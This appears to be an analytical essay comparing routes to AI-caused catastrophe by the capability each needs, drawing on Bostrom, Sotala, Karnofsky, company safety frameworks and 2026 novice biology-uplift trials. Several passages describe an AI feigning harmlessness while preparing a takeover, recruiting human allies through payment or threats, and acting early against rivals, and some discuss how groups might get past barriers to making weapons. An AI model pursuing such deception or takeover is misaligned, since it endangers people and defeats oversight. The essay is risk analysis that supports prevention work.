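# Comparing routes to AI catastrophe by the capability each requires

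## Routes, thresholds and the gap between thinking and acting

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems contribute to harm on a global scale, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Early writing mostly considered one scenario, in which a machine far more intelligent than humanity escapes its developers and takes over the world. Later authors split that scenario into separate causal paths. These paths require quite different levels of AI capability, so they also differ in how soon they could become dangerous and which defences would help.

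A route is a causal path from the use or actions of an AI system to a stated catastrophe. Many warnings leave the path out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper that tries to map such paths, finds the case for human extinction mostly vague, with few step-by-step accounts of how systems would get from their present abilities to a catastrophe. Four routes are concrete enough to compare, and they appear here in no order of danger:

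- Engineered pandemic: someone uses AI help to make and release a pathogen that then spreads from person to person.
- Cyberattack on infrastructure: an attacker uses AI to break into the computers that run power, water, payments or hospitals, and to keep those services down.
- Mass persuasion: AI systems change what many people, or a few people in powerful posts, believe and do, until those people bring the catastrophe about themselves.
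- Advanced manufacturing: AI systems design and run machines, from robot factories to devices that copy themselves, which give whoever controls them physical force without human labour.

### From superpowers to crucial capabilities

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified six skills that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world, and called them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online reading group, lists them as intelligence amplification (the AI improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. In the takeover Bostrom sketches, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes the main force in its own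 improvement, prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and then strikes openly.

Hacking and social manipulation on that list correspond to the cyber and persuasion routes, and technology research could lead to either of the others. Having one skill can also help an AI gain others. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that hacking could bring in money, which could be combined with ordinary human social skill to recruit AI researchers. But the list doesn't help much in working out which danger will become possible first, because each ability on it surpasses all of civilisation's, and most of the interesting cases involve abilities well below that level.

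Holden Karnofsky, a writer on long-term AI risk, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the danger does not require superpowers. He supposed an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that costs far more to train than to run. Estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra imply that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The figures depend heavily on the assumed costs, but even if they are far too high, copies of a system no better than one engineer may together do the work of many engineers.

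Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, also lowered the level of capability required, but by a different argument. He conceded to critics that the takeover story is so detailed that it is easy to doubt. He replied that the paths to catastrophe are disjunctive, meaning that any one of them would be bad enough. He replaced superintelligence with "crucial capabilities", the particular abilities with which an AI could do major damage. He named social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and added that others no doubt exist. An AI might have one of these and be mediocre at everything else. In the book chapter that the post condenses, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala allowed that these capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

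Sotala also separated two levels of success. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take lasting control of the world. Sotala added the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, and set the threshold for catastrophe at ten million deaths. This second term covers an AI system that destroys both humanity and itself, which would never have held a decisive advantage under Bostrom's definition because it would not have gained lasting control.

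The lower level also changes when an AI might act. A system that could eventually dominate the world might act before it is able to, although one would expect it to wait. Sotala gives the example of two such systems, each with reason to fear that the other will move first. Either may then act on a small chance of success if waiting would reduce that chance further. In one of his scenarios, many weak systems act early for this reason, and some cause catastrophic damage before anyone contains them.

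However, the disjunctive argument works only if at least one route is within reach of a system that somebody might actually build. If several routes are each nearly impossible, the chance that any of them happens is still close to zero. Judging whether a route is within reach requires looking at what it demands besides intelligence.

### What remains after the thinking

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this problem. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over their surroundings. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such power. He suggested that a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse. The elephant has a far larger brain but no particular power over mice. The analogy is loose, since an AI trained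 on human writing starts with knowledge that no early brain had. Still, Davis is right that intelligence can increase without a matching increase in power, and two ordinary jobs show where this happens.

Translating a letter is nearly all thinking. Once the translator knows how each sentence should read in the other language, only typing is left, so a machine that can do the thinking can do the job. A competent roofer can plan a roof replacement in an evening, but then needs scaffolding, several tonnes of tiles, a permit, a run of dry days, a few people willing to work at height, and a hose to test for leaks. A planner ten times as clever would waste fewer tiles and might prevent a leak or two, but the work would still take days.

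The cognition-to-action gap is everything a route still needs once the thinking is done: physical labor, materials, access, time, tests and other people's cooperation. Tests are the easiest to overlook because they can look like part of the thinking. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that, across technology as a whole, many people normally have to tinker at one level before anyone has the insights needed for the next. He estimates the delay between human-level AI and an AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than two years, 50% that it is less than ten and 75% that it is less than fifty. These are one writer's guesses, but their wide spread suggests he is unsure whether AI's ability to improve itself, which would shorten the delay, outweighs the need to tinker,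 which would lengthen it.

An AI could also narrow the gap between thinking and acting. Karnofsky answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies through payment, promises or threats, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn the money for all this by trading or research. This is a fair answer, but it introduces other problems. The AI would have to persuade people to become allies, those allies could talk to the police, and an ally without the right manual skill would fail at hands-on work however good the instructions were.

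### Capability thresholds

Sotala suggested future work on how capable an AI would have to be, in one crucial capability, to count as dangerous. One answer is a capability threshold, which is the lowest level of AI capability at which an attempt at a route has a stated chance of success. The comparison of the four routes uses 50%. If *p(c)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the help of AI at capability level *c*, the threshold is the smallest *c* for which *p(c)* ≥ 0.5.

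The definition excludes motive, so a route with a low threshold may be one that nobody tries. There is also risk below the threshold. If an attempt has only a 5% chance of success, the AI is well short of the threshold, but if twenty groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The threshold depends on what one holds fixed, as Bostrom's book illustrates. He defines the wise-singleton sustainability threshold as the set of capabilities with which a patient, careful and internally united agent without opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises him, this threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence already exceeds it. This is less alarming than it sounds because Bostrom assumes unlimited patience and no opponents. With opponents, the threshold for the same outcome rises, and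 nobody can say with much confidence how far.

A capability threshold is only meaningful once the outcome, the actor and the state of the world's defences are specified. Sotala notes that the level of offensive biological capability that poses a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. A better vaccine programme therefore raises the threshold and neglect lowers it, even if AI doesn't change. A commenter on Sotala's post suggested that work on biological security or on reducing nuclear arsenals may also protect against an AI that pursues its own goals, because pathogens and warheads are among the tools it would try to use, but was unsure how much weight this should carry. The threshold also depends on the actor. In Sotala's example, someone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence, so that person's threshold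 for AI help is zero.

Capability has no single scale, so it is not obvious what it means for a hacking threshold to be "lower" than a biology threshold. But developers mostly build general-purpose systems, which improve at many things together. A workable definition is that one threshold is lower than another if successive generations of these systems would reach it earlier. This ranks the thresholds roughly but doesn't show how far apart they are.

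### Three outcomes

The comparison uses three outcomes.

- Damage above $100 billion.
- Tens of millions of deaths.
- Extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

Published measures of harm are close to these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company watches for, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's comparable *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses COVID-19 as its measure for novel chemical and biological weapons. Sotala's ten million deaths are at the bottom edge of the middle outcome. For the gravest outcome, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defines existential risk in the usual way, as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

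That last outcome combines extinction and control, which have rather different requirements. An attacker seeking extinction must reach everyone, including people in hiding, but need not survive the attack, whereas one seeking control must survive and stay on top. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction because the holder might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. It also notes that the capability required depends on the era, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

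Kasirzadeh raises a problem for any scheme that sorts catastrophes by size. Most authors picture a decisive event, but she also considers an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Sotala similarly worries that a "mere" catastrophe could leave institutions too disordered to stop the next AI project from going wrong. A threshold describes a single attempt, so it fits decisive events best. If Kasirzadeh is right, a series of $100 billion disasters could matter more for human survival than their individual sizes suggest.

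### Three actors

The actors are a novice with AI help, a state or well-funded group with AI help, and an AI system acting for itself. Anthropic's thresholds use nearly the same categories. One covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another covers a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes, which is far more capable than a lone student but much less capable than a state. A third covers misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those of their developers.

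For the human actors, what matters is uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's or group's chance of success compared with the tools they already had. The choice of baseline causes problems in practice, because a new model may provide a lot of uplift over the tools of 2021 but hardly any over last year's model. OpenAI measures help to novices with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

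Company thresholds also differ from the 50% kind in that they don't specify a chance of success. Anthropic writes of AI that can "significantly help" a would-be attacker, and OpenAI of "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI is actively using its thresholds, and in May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach. That August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then unreleased. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed the model at that level. Under the framework a model is critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. This is a judgement about what the model can do. The chance that an attacker would cause $100 billion of damage with it also depends on the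 attacker and on the people defending those systems.

An AI system acting for itself has to cross the gap between thinking and acting without a human who shares its aim. For some outcomes, this may make its threshold the highest of the three, but access can make up for limited ability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems requires only "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, provided that people rely on the system heavily and have given it extensive access to sensitive assets. Sotala lists reasons why owners might grant such access: competitive pressure, criminal purposes, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, or desperation. He also describes a company whose AI is officially confined to giving advice, but whose managers carry out whatever it recommends because it has never been wrong and none of them wants to risk their job by overruling it.

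## How to measure the gap a route must cross

We can compare routes as different as a pandemic and a robot factory because every route passes through four stages. Design is working out what to do and how to do it. Execution is doing it in the world for the first time. Spread is the growth of the harm from that first act to the size of the stated outcome. Persistence is the harm's survival despite the response, which includes whatever doctors, repair crews, police, armies and ordinary people do to stop it. Each stage may contain many steps.

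| Stage | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Mass persuasion | Advanced manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose and plan a pathogen | Find weaknesses in the target's systems | Work out whom to convince, and of what | Design the machines |
| Execution | Make it and release it | Break in and shut something down | Reach people and hold their attention | Build the first machines |
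| Spread | Infection passes from person to person | The attack reaches further systems | Many people, or a powerful few, act on the belief | Machines build more machines |
| Persistence | Outlasts isolation, treatment and vaccines | Outlasts repairs and restored backups | Outlasts rebuttals and second thoughts | Outlasts shutdown, seizure and shortages |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* divides its paths differently, into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. That division helps in deciding where to put a safeguard, but nearly all the difficult steps fall between the hazard and the event. The four stages separate knowledge from manual work, and they also allow for an attack that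 begins well and then fails.

### How far thinking helps at each stage

Thinking helps most with design, though how much it helps depends on the field. A programmer can run a new program on a test machine and see within minutes whether it works, but testing in biology takes longer. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera reports microbiologist Michael Montague's view that designing a virus is harder than rocketry. Rocket engineers work with known physics and can see from a failed test which part broke, whereas a biologist with a design that looks right on paper may still not know whether any living thing could have those properties. A better designer might waste fewer trials, but Olvera argues that the data needed to skip trials altogether do not exist yet.

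The routes differ most in execution. Breaking into a computer and holding an online conversation both happen through software, so an AI can do them itself. Growing an organism or assembling a machine takes hands, and often tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to write down. Olvera's example is pipetting, the transfer of small measured amounts of liquid, for which the right position and speed vary with the task. An AI can describe good pipetting but can't supply the physical skill. Still, people would probably learn faster from an AI that sees a photograph of each failed attempt than from a printed manual, so AI can help with physical steps too.

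Harm may spread without further planning. An infection that passes easily between people keeps spreading however clever its maker is, so the design stage matters a lot on that route. Copies of a program cost almost nothing, but an attack that works on one company's systems may fail on another's. Machines that build machines are delayed by the need for materials, parts and electricity. Better planning could shorten the delay, perhaps by a lot, but not remove it.

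How long the harm persists depends on opponents, who can adapt. If attackers and defenders both have AI, an improvement in AI may help either side. The response also involves physical steps, such as manufacturing vaccines and moving replacement electrical transformers by road. How long the harm must last depends on the outcome. A few weeks may be enough for $100 billion of damage, whereas extinction requires the harm to outlast every response.

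### The chain formula

If a plan has *n* steps and every one of them must succeed, its chance of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that step *i* succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded. The product falls quickly as steps accumulate. Olvera applies the formula to biological weapons and notes that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall.

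Moderate AI help at every step can turn a plan that is very unlikely to work into one that probably will. A hypothetical plan with five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, works about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI help raises each step's chance to 0.9, the plan works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Now suppose that three of the steps are physical and that AI leaves each with a 0.5 chance of success. Raising the other two to 0.9 gives the plan a 0.9² × 0.5³, or 10%, chance of success. Even if perfect thinking made those two steps certain, the plan would succeed only 12.5% of the time. More intelligence can't raise this figure unless it changes the physical steps or the plan. Such a plan therefore has no capability threshold under the 50% definition. Raising each physical step to about 0.79 would give it one.

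Olvera concludes from this kind of arithmetic that an unskilled attacker who gets help with some steps still has extremely low odds of success. This is fair for a single attempt, but going from 3% to 10% more than triples the chance of success, which matters if many people try.

### Ways past the ceiling

The 12.5% ceiling applies to one attempt. If six groups try independently, each with a 12.5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.875⁶, or 55%. With five groups it is 49%, so a better-than-even chance requires at least six. The more modest AI help in the example, which raises the probability of success at two steps to 0.9, increases the chance that at least one of six groups succeeds from 17% to 47%.

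Independence is a strong assumption, though. Groups that take advice from the same AI model may repeat its mistakes, and one group's failure may alert the police to the others. If all six attempts succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 12.5%. The real chance would probably be between that and the figure for independent attempts.

A group may also repeat a single step instead of starting again. With three tries at a step that works half the time, the chance of getting through it is 87.5%. The chance of getting through three such steps in a row is 67%, far above the supposed ceiling. However, the group has to notice each failure, survive it and have the means for another try. Olvera describes how hard this would be in a hidden laboratory. Checking whether a step has worked is risky, a group that skips the check discovers the failure several steps later, and a call to a repair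 technician could expose the project. A state laboratory can repeat its steps much more freely, so the same AI help may have quite different effects for the two groups.

An AI without hands could hire people who have the skill, but the plan would then need an extra step, which is finding a specialist who will do the work and keep quiet about it. Suppose the specialist succeeds at the physical step 90% of the time. If recruitment succeeds 60% of the time, the two steps together succeed 54% of the time, hardly better than the original 50%. An AI persuasive enough to recruit successfully 90% of the time would make up for its lack of hands, because the two steps together would succeed 81% of the time, and three such pairs would succeed 53% of the time.

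A planner may improve its chance of success most by choosing a different plan. If a plan includes one physical step with a 50% chance of working, even perfect thinking can't raise the plan's chance of success above 50%, but a plan with no physical steps has no limit below 100%. A capable planner would presumably look for plans without physical steps first, so a low limit on one plan is weak evidence of the limit when the planner can choose freely among plans.

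Some of the remaining problems come from the estimates fed into the formula. Suppose half of all groups are experts who succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying five of these averages gives 3%. Yet about 30% of the groups would finish, nearly all of them experts. The formula still holds, because a group that has passed four steps is almost certainly expert and its chance of passing the fifth is close to 90%. But an experiment that tests every group on each step separately would measure only the 50% average.

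An analyst can also easily make any plan look hopeless by listing more steps. If the analyst splits a step with a 0.5 chance of success into two equally likely steps, each should get about 0.71, because the two chances multiply to 0.5. Giving each step 0.5 instead halves the plan's estimated chance of success without any new evidence.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes linear paths to disaster from non-linear ones, in which small failures amplify each other, as when a minor disruption spreads through a tightly run supply chain. The paper classes chemical and biological weapons as linear, so the chain formula suits them fairly well. In a cascade through connected systems, an attacker could need to get fewer things right than a list of steps suggests.

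### Karnofsky's tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was an early attempt to set a danger level for each route. A tripwire is a capability that should trigger costly precautions. It is the X in a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place", which comes with a promise to delay the model if necessary. Companies had already published similar triggers, but Karnofsky observed that they explained little about how they had chosen them.

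He set out five criteria for a good tripwire. The capability should pose a plausible threat, quick and cheap measures should not be enough to remove that threat, and the potential damage should be very high. The capability should also be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test, and it should be one that might arrive relatively soon. For damage, he looked for a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing over $10 billion.

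The damage has to stay high after society reacts, which rules out some alarming abilities. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. An AI might be very good at it, but early losses could lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the total became catastrophic. Fraud may therefore pass the execution stage easily but fail at the persistence stage.

Karnofsky also assumed that AI would work like a remote worker. It could converse, write code, make plans and use the internet, but could not do work that relies on physical presence or personal relationships. He therefore considered AI that finds software flaws but not AI that spies on people in person. This assumption determines from the start which steps of a chain AI can take over, and it would no longer hold if robots were cheap and capable.

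He paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within about a year.

| Tripwire capability | Limit eval | Karnofsky's case for high damage |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices with AI attempt safe laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty, against a control group without it | COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars |
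| Bring moderately resourced state weapons programmes up to the level of a top expert team of 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take the best experts | An engineered weapon could do more damage than a natural pandemic |
| Bring a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations up to the level of the best intelligence services | Professionals with AI attack partners who have agreed to it | Hard to estimate, and probably weaker than for some other tripwires |
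| Dramatically speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws | Specialists see whether AI raises their rate of discovery | The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion; tens of billions a year is plausible |
| Dramatically increase the effect of professional persuasion per dollar | Experts try to beat the best known cost per vote changed | Hard to quantify; includes damage to the legitimacy of elections |
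| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | AI attempts the work of real AI researchers | Speculative, but possibly as high as extinction |

Limit evals address a weakness in ordinary testing. Most tests in 2024, such as questions about weapons rather than supervised laboratory work, were much easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Passing a limit eval does not prove that a model is dangerous either, because a controlled trial differs from a real attack. Karnofsky thinks no further practical test would remain at that point, so developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

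His tripwire for novice weapon-makers is the closest of the six to a capability threshold. It specifies an actor with a college education and moderate time and money but no deep relevant expertise, and it requires "a substantial chance of succeeding". The persuasion tripwire is a ratio of effect to cost, and the one for software flaws is a rate of discovery. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from either would require a further model of what happens next. He proposes no tripwire for advanced manufacturing, though he mentions robotics as a field that might need its own and suggests that automated AI research would probably serve as an earlier warning.

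Karnofsky acknowledged that the evidence was thin. He and his collaborators made rough damage estimates after talking to companies, government institutes and outside experts, but none of the underlying threat models had yet been described in a detailed public report. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

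### How the companies word their levels

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", according to the company's wording in the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

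The company applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a separate list of dangers that OpenAI does not yet understand well or know how to test, including AI systems copying themselves without permission.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds to the Critical level for cybersecurity the condition that the model has "the right tools and access". A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized the High level as vague and dependent on automation, since AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. The post also called the Critical level extremely high, yet OpenAI placed a model at that level less than seventeen months after publishing this version of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger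 more broadly. Its cyber offence category covers AI that enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing their potential impact.

OpenAI no longer has a capability level for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He quotes the old Critical level, which required content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. He accepts that society must provide much of the answer to persuasion, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it.

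Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes its levels in more detail but covers fewer of the four routes. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns AI that can help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known types of weapon and deploy them. The higher one concerns AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise in novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The policy's list of thresholds includes none for cyberattacks or persuasion.

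Of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated research in key fields comes closest to covering advanced manufacturing, because it names robotics, energy and weapons development as well as AI. For now the company tests only AI research, for which it gives figures. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

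Even a numerical definition can be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company's February 2026 policy defined a threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, so the two readings could put the threshold at quite different points.

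Karnofsky quotes the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, whose first biological level described a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", compared with other means. The three companies' lowest biological levels are fairly close but not interchangeable. Anthropic's includes deployment, whereas Google DeepMind's 2024 wording covers only development. If deployment were a further step with a 50% chance of success, a model that gave a novice a 50% chance of developing a biothreat would give the novice only a 25% chance of both developing and deploying it.

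These definitions keep changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated partly from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Why a High in one field cannot be ranked against a level in another

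The companies wrote these levels to decide when to add precautions. Within one field, the levels are ordered by danger, so a model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is more dangerous in that field than one at High. A High rating in two different fields means that similar rules apply before release, but an attacker's chance of success may differ between them.

The levels differ in almost everything that defines a capability threshold. OpenAI's biological level concerns help to a novice, while its Critical cyber level concerns what a model can do on its own. The levels also cover different parts of the chain. Finding and exploiting a software flaw covers design and part of execution, but a resulting power outage may last only hours. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers much more of the route, because it runs from design through dissemination and also sets a scale of harm.

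A model with a lower capability label can be more dangerous than one with a higher label, as an invented example shows. Suppose a Critical cyber model gives an attacker chances of 0.95 at design, 0.9 at execution, 0.5 at spread and 0.2 at persistence, which multiply to 8.6%. Suppose a High biological model gives another attacker chances of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 at the same stages, which multiply to 8.8%. The High model is slightly more dangerous, though a small change to any of these numbers could reverse the order.

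To put the levels on one scale, companies would have to specify every term of a capability threshold, including the probability of success, which their definitions leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where firms are expected to state the probability and severity of harm they will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining this tolerance, and many thresholds used terms such as "severe" that nobody could measure. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, and they measure the companies' documents rather than their conduct.

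Some of the missing numbers can be measured. A limit eval with novices in a safe laboratory would give a success rate for part of the execution stage, and a trial attack on a willing company would give one for a break-in. Spread and persistence are harder to test, because a realistic trial would involve infecting a population or keeping a power grid switched off. For those stages analysts have to rely on past disasters, simulations and judgement, so their estimates would have wide margins of error even on a common scale.

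## Engineered pandemics

Once a contagious pathogen has begun to infect people, it spreads without further planning, money or help, and arresting whoever released it would not slow it down. Almost all of the cognition-to-action gap on the pandemic route therefore lies in execution, which means making and releasing the pathogen.

Design is easier when the pathogen already exists, because biologists know what it can do. A new pathogen might be more dangerous than anything in nature, but it is much harder to design. Execution takes materials, equipment, a workspace and considerable manual skill. The makers must also avoid infecting themselves or attracting attention, and a hidden group has no safe way to learn beforehand how well its pathogen spreads between people.

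The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people one infected person infects. If *R* stays at 2, a single case leads to about 33 million new cases in the 25th round of infection (2²⁵). At 1.5, it leads to only about 25,000 in the same round. If *R* stays below 1, the outbreak dies out. At 0.8, for example, one case leads to about five cases in total, including the first (1/(1 − 0.8) = 5).

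Isolation, masks, treatment and vaccines all work at least partly by lowering *R*, and these sums show that even a moderate reduction can mean far fewer cases after a few months. In a real outbreak, *R* also changes as people grow cautious or become immune. At this point, defenders can do much more to slow the pathogen than the attacker can do to help it. It is much harder to determine whether any pandemic could kill everyone than whether one could cost $100 billion.

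### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known group to have had both the money and the intent to carry out mass killings is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. It had its own laboratories and several trained scientists, including a biologist who had done graduate work in virology. Members released biological material in and around Tokyo several times, but as far as anyone knows these releases killed nobody. Investigators and former members later attributed the failures to unsuitable starting material, poor production and faulty equipment. Aum had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

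Aum's biological programme failed at execution, although it had experienced members and enough money. The main agents it worked on don't spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would not have started a pandemic.

Aum failed partly for lack of advice, so its failure doesn't show that biology is too hard for terrorists. A competent colleague might have looked at its results and explained that the material was harmless. Researchers can test whether AI can give this kind of advice to people who have no such colleague, at least for safe laboratory work.

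### An experiment at the computer and one at the bench

In February 2026, two research groups published experiments on how much AI helps people with little or no training in biology, one studying work on a computer and the other work in a laboratory. The groups used overlapping sets of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from mid-2025, so the quality of the AI probably doesn't explain the difference in their results.

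The computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), recruited 57 novices. It was a joint project of the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. Over two months they answered difficult biology questions, with AI on some tasks and only the internet on others. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without AI. The problems came from eight sets on subjects such as virology troubleshooting, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

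In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the control group, an increase of roughly three and a half times. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the team had expert scores. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

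The AI models often scored higher working alone than the novices did with their help, apparently because the novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers. AI also brought no benefit on one long virology problem, where participants scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. The organisers had given everyone the published paper describing the relevant method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of the advantage. An omitted instruction and some model refusals make that result hard to interpret, but AI plausibly adds less when someone already has the right document.

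*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which involved 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants then attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and can't replicate by itself, and Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that scientists generally consider it simpler to build than some viruses that cause disease.

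Participants had safety training and a general lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to work out for themselves which methods and materials each task needed, and they could try as often as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
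|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result is in the last row. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks, so one more completion in the AI group or one fewer in the internet group would have closed the gap. AI clearly didn't turn most novices into competent virus-makers. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, because far fewer people finished than its organisers had expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected this only about 36% of the time.

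They combined all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. Even the top of the second interval would raise the internet group's 6.6% to only about 15%, far below the 50% in the definition of a capability threshold.

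Before the results came out, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well novices would do, and especially how much AI would help them. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of present risk somewhat.

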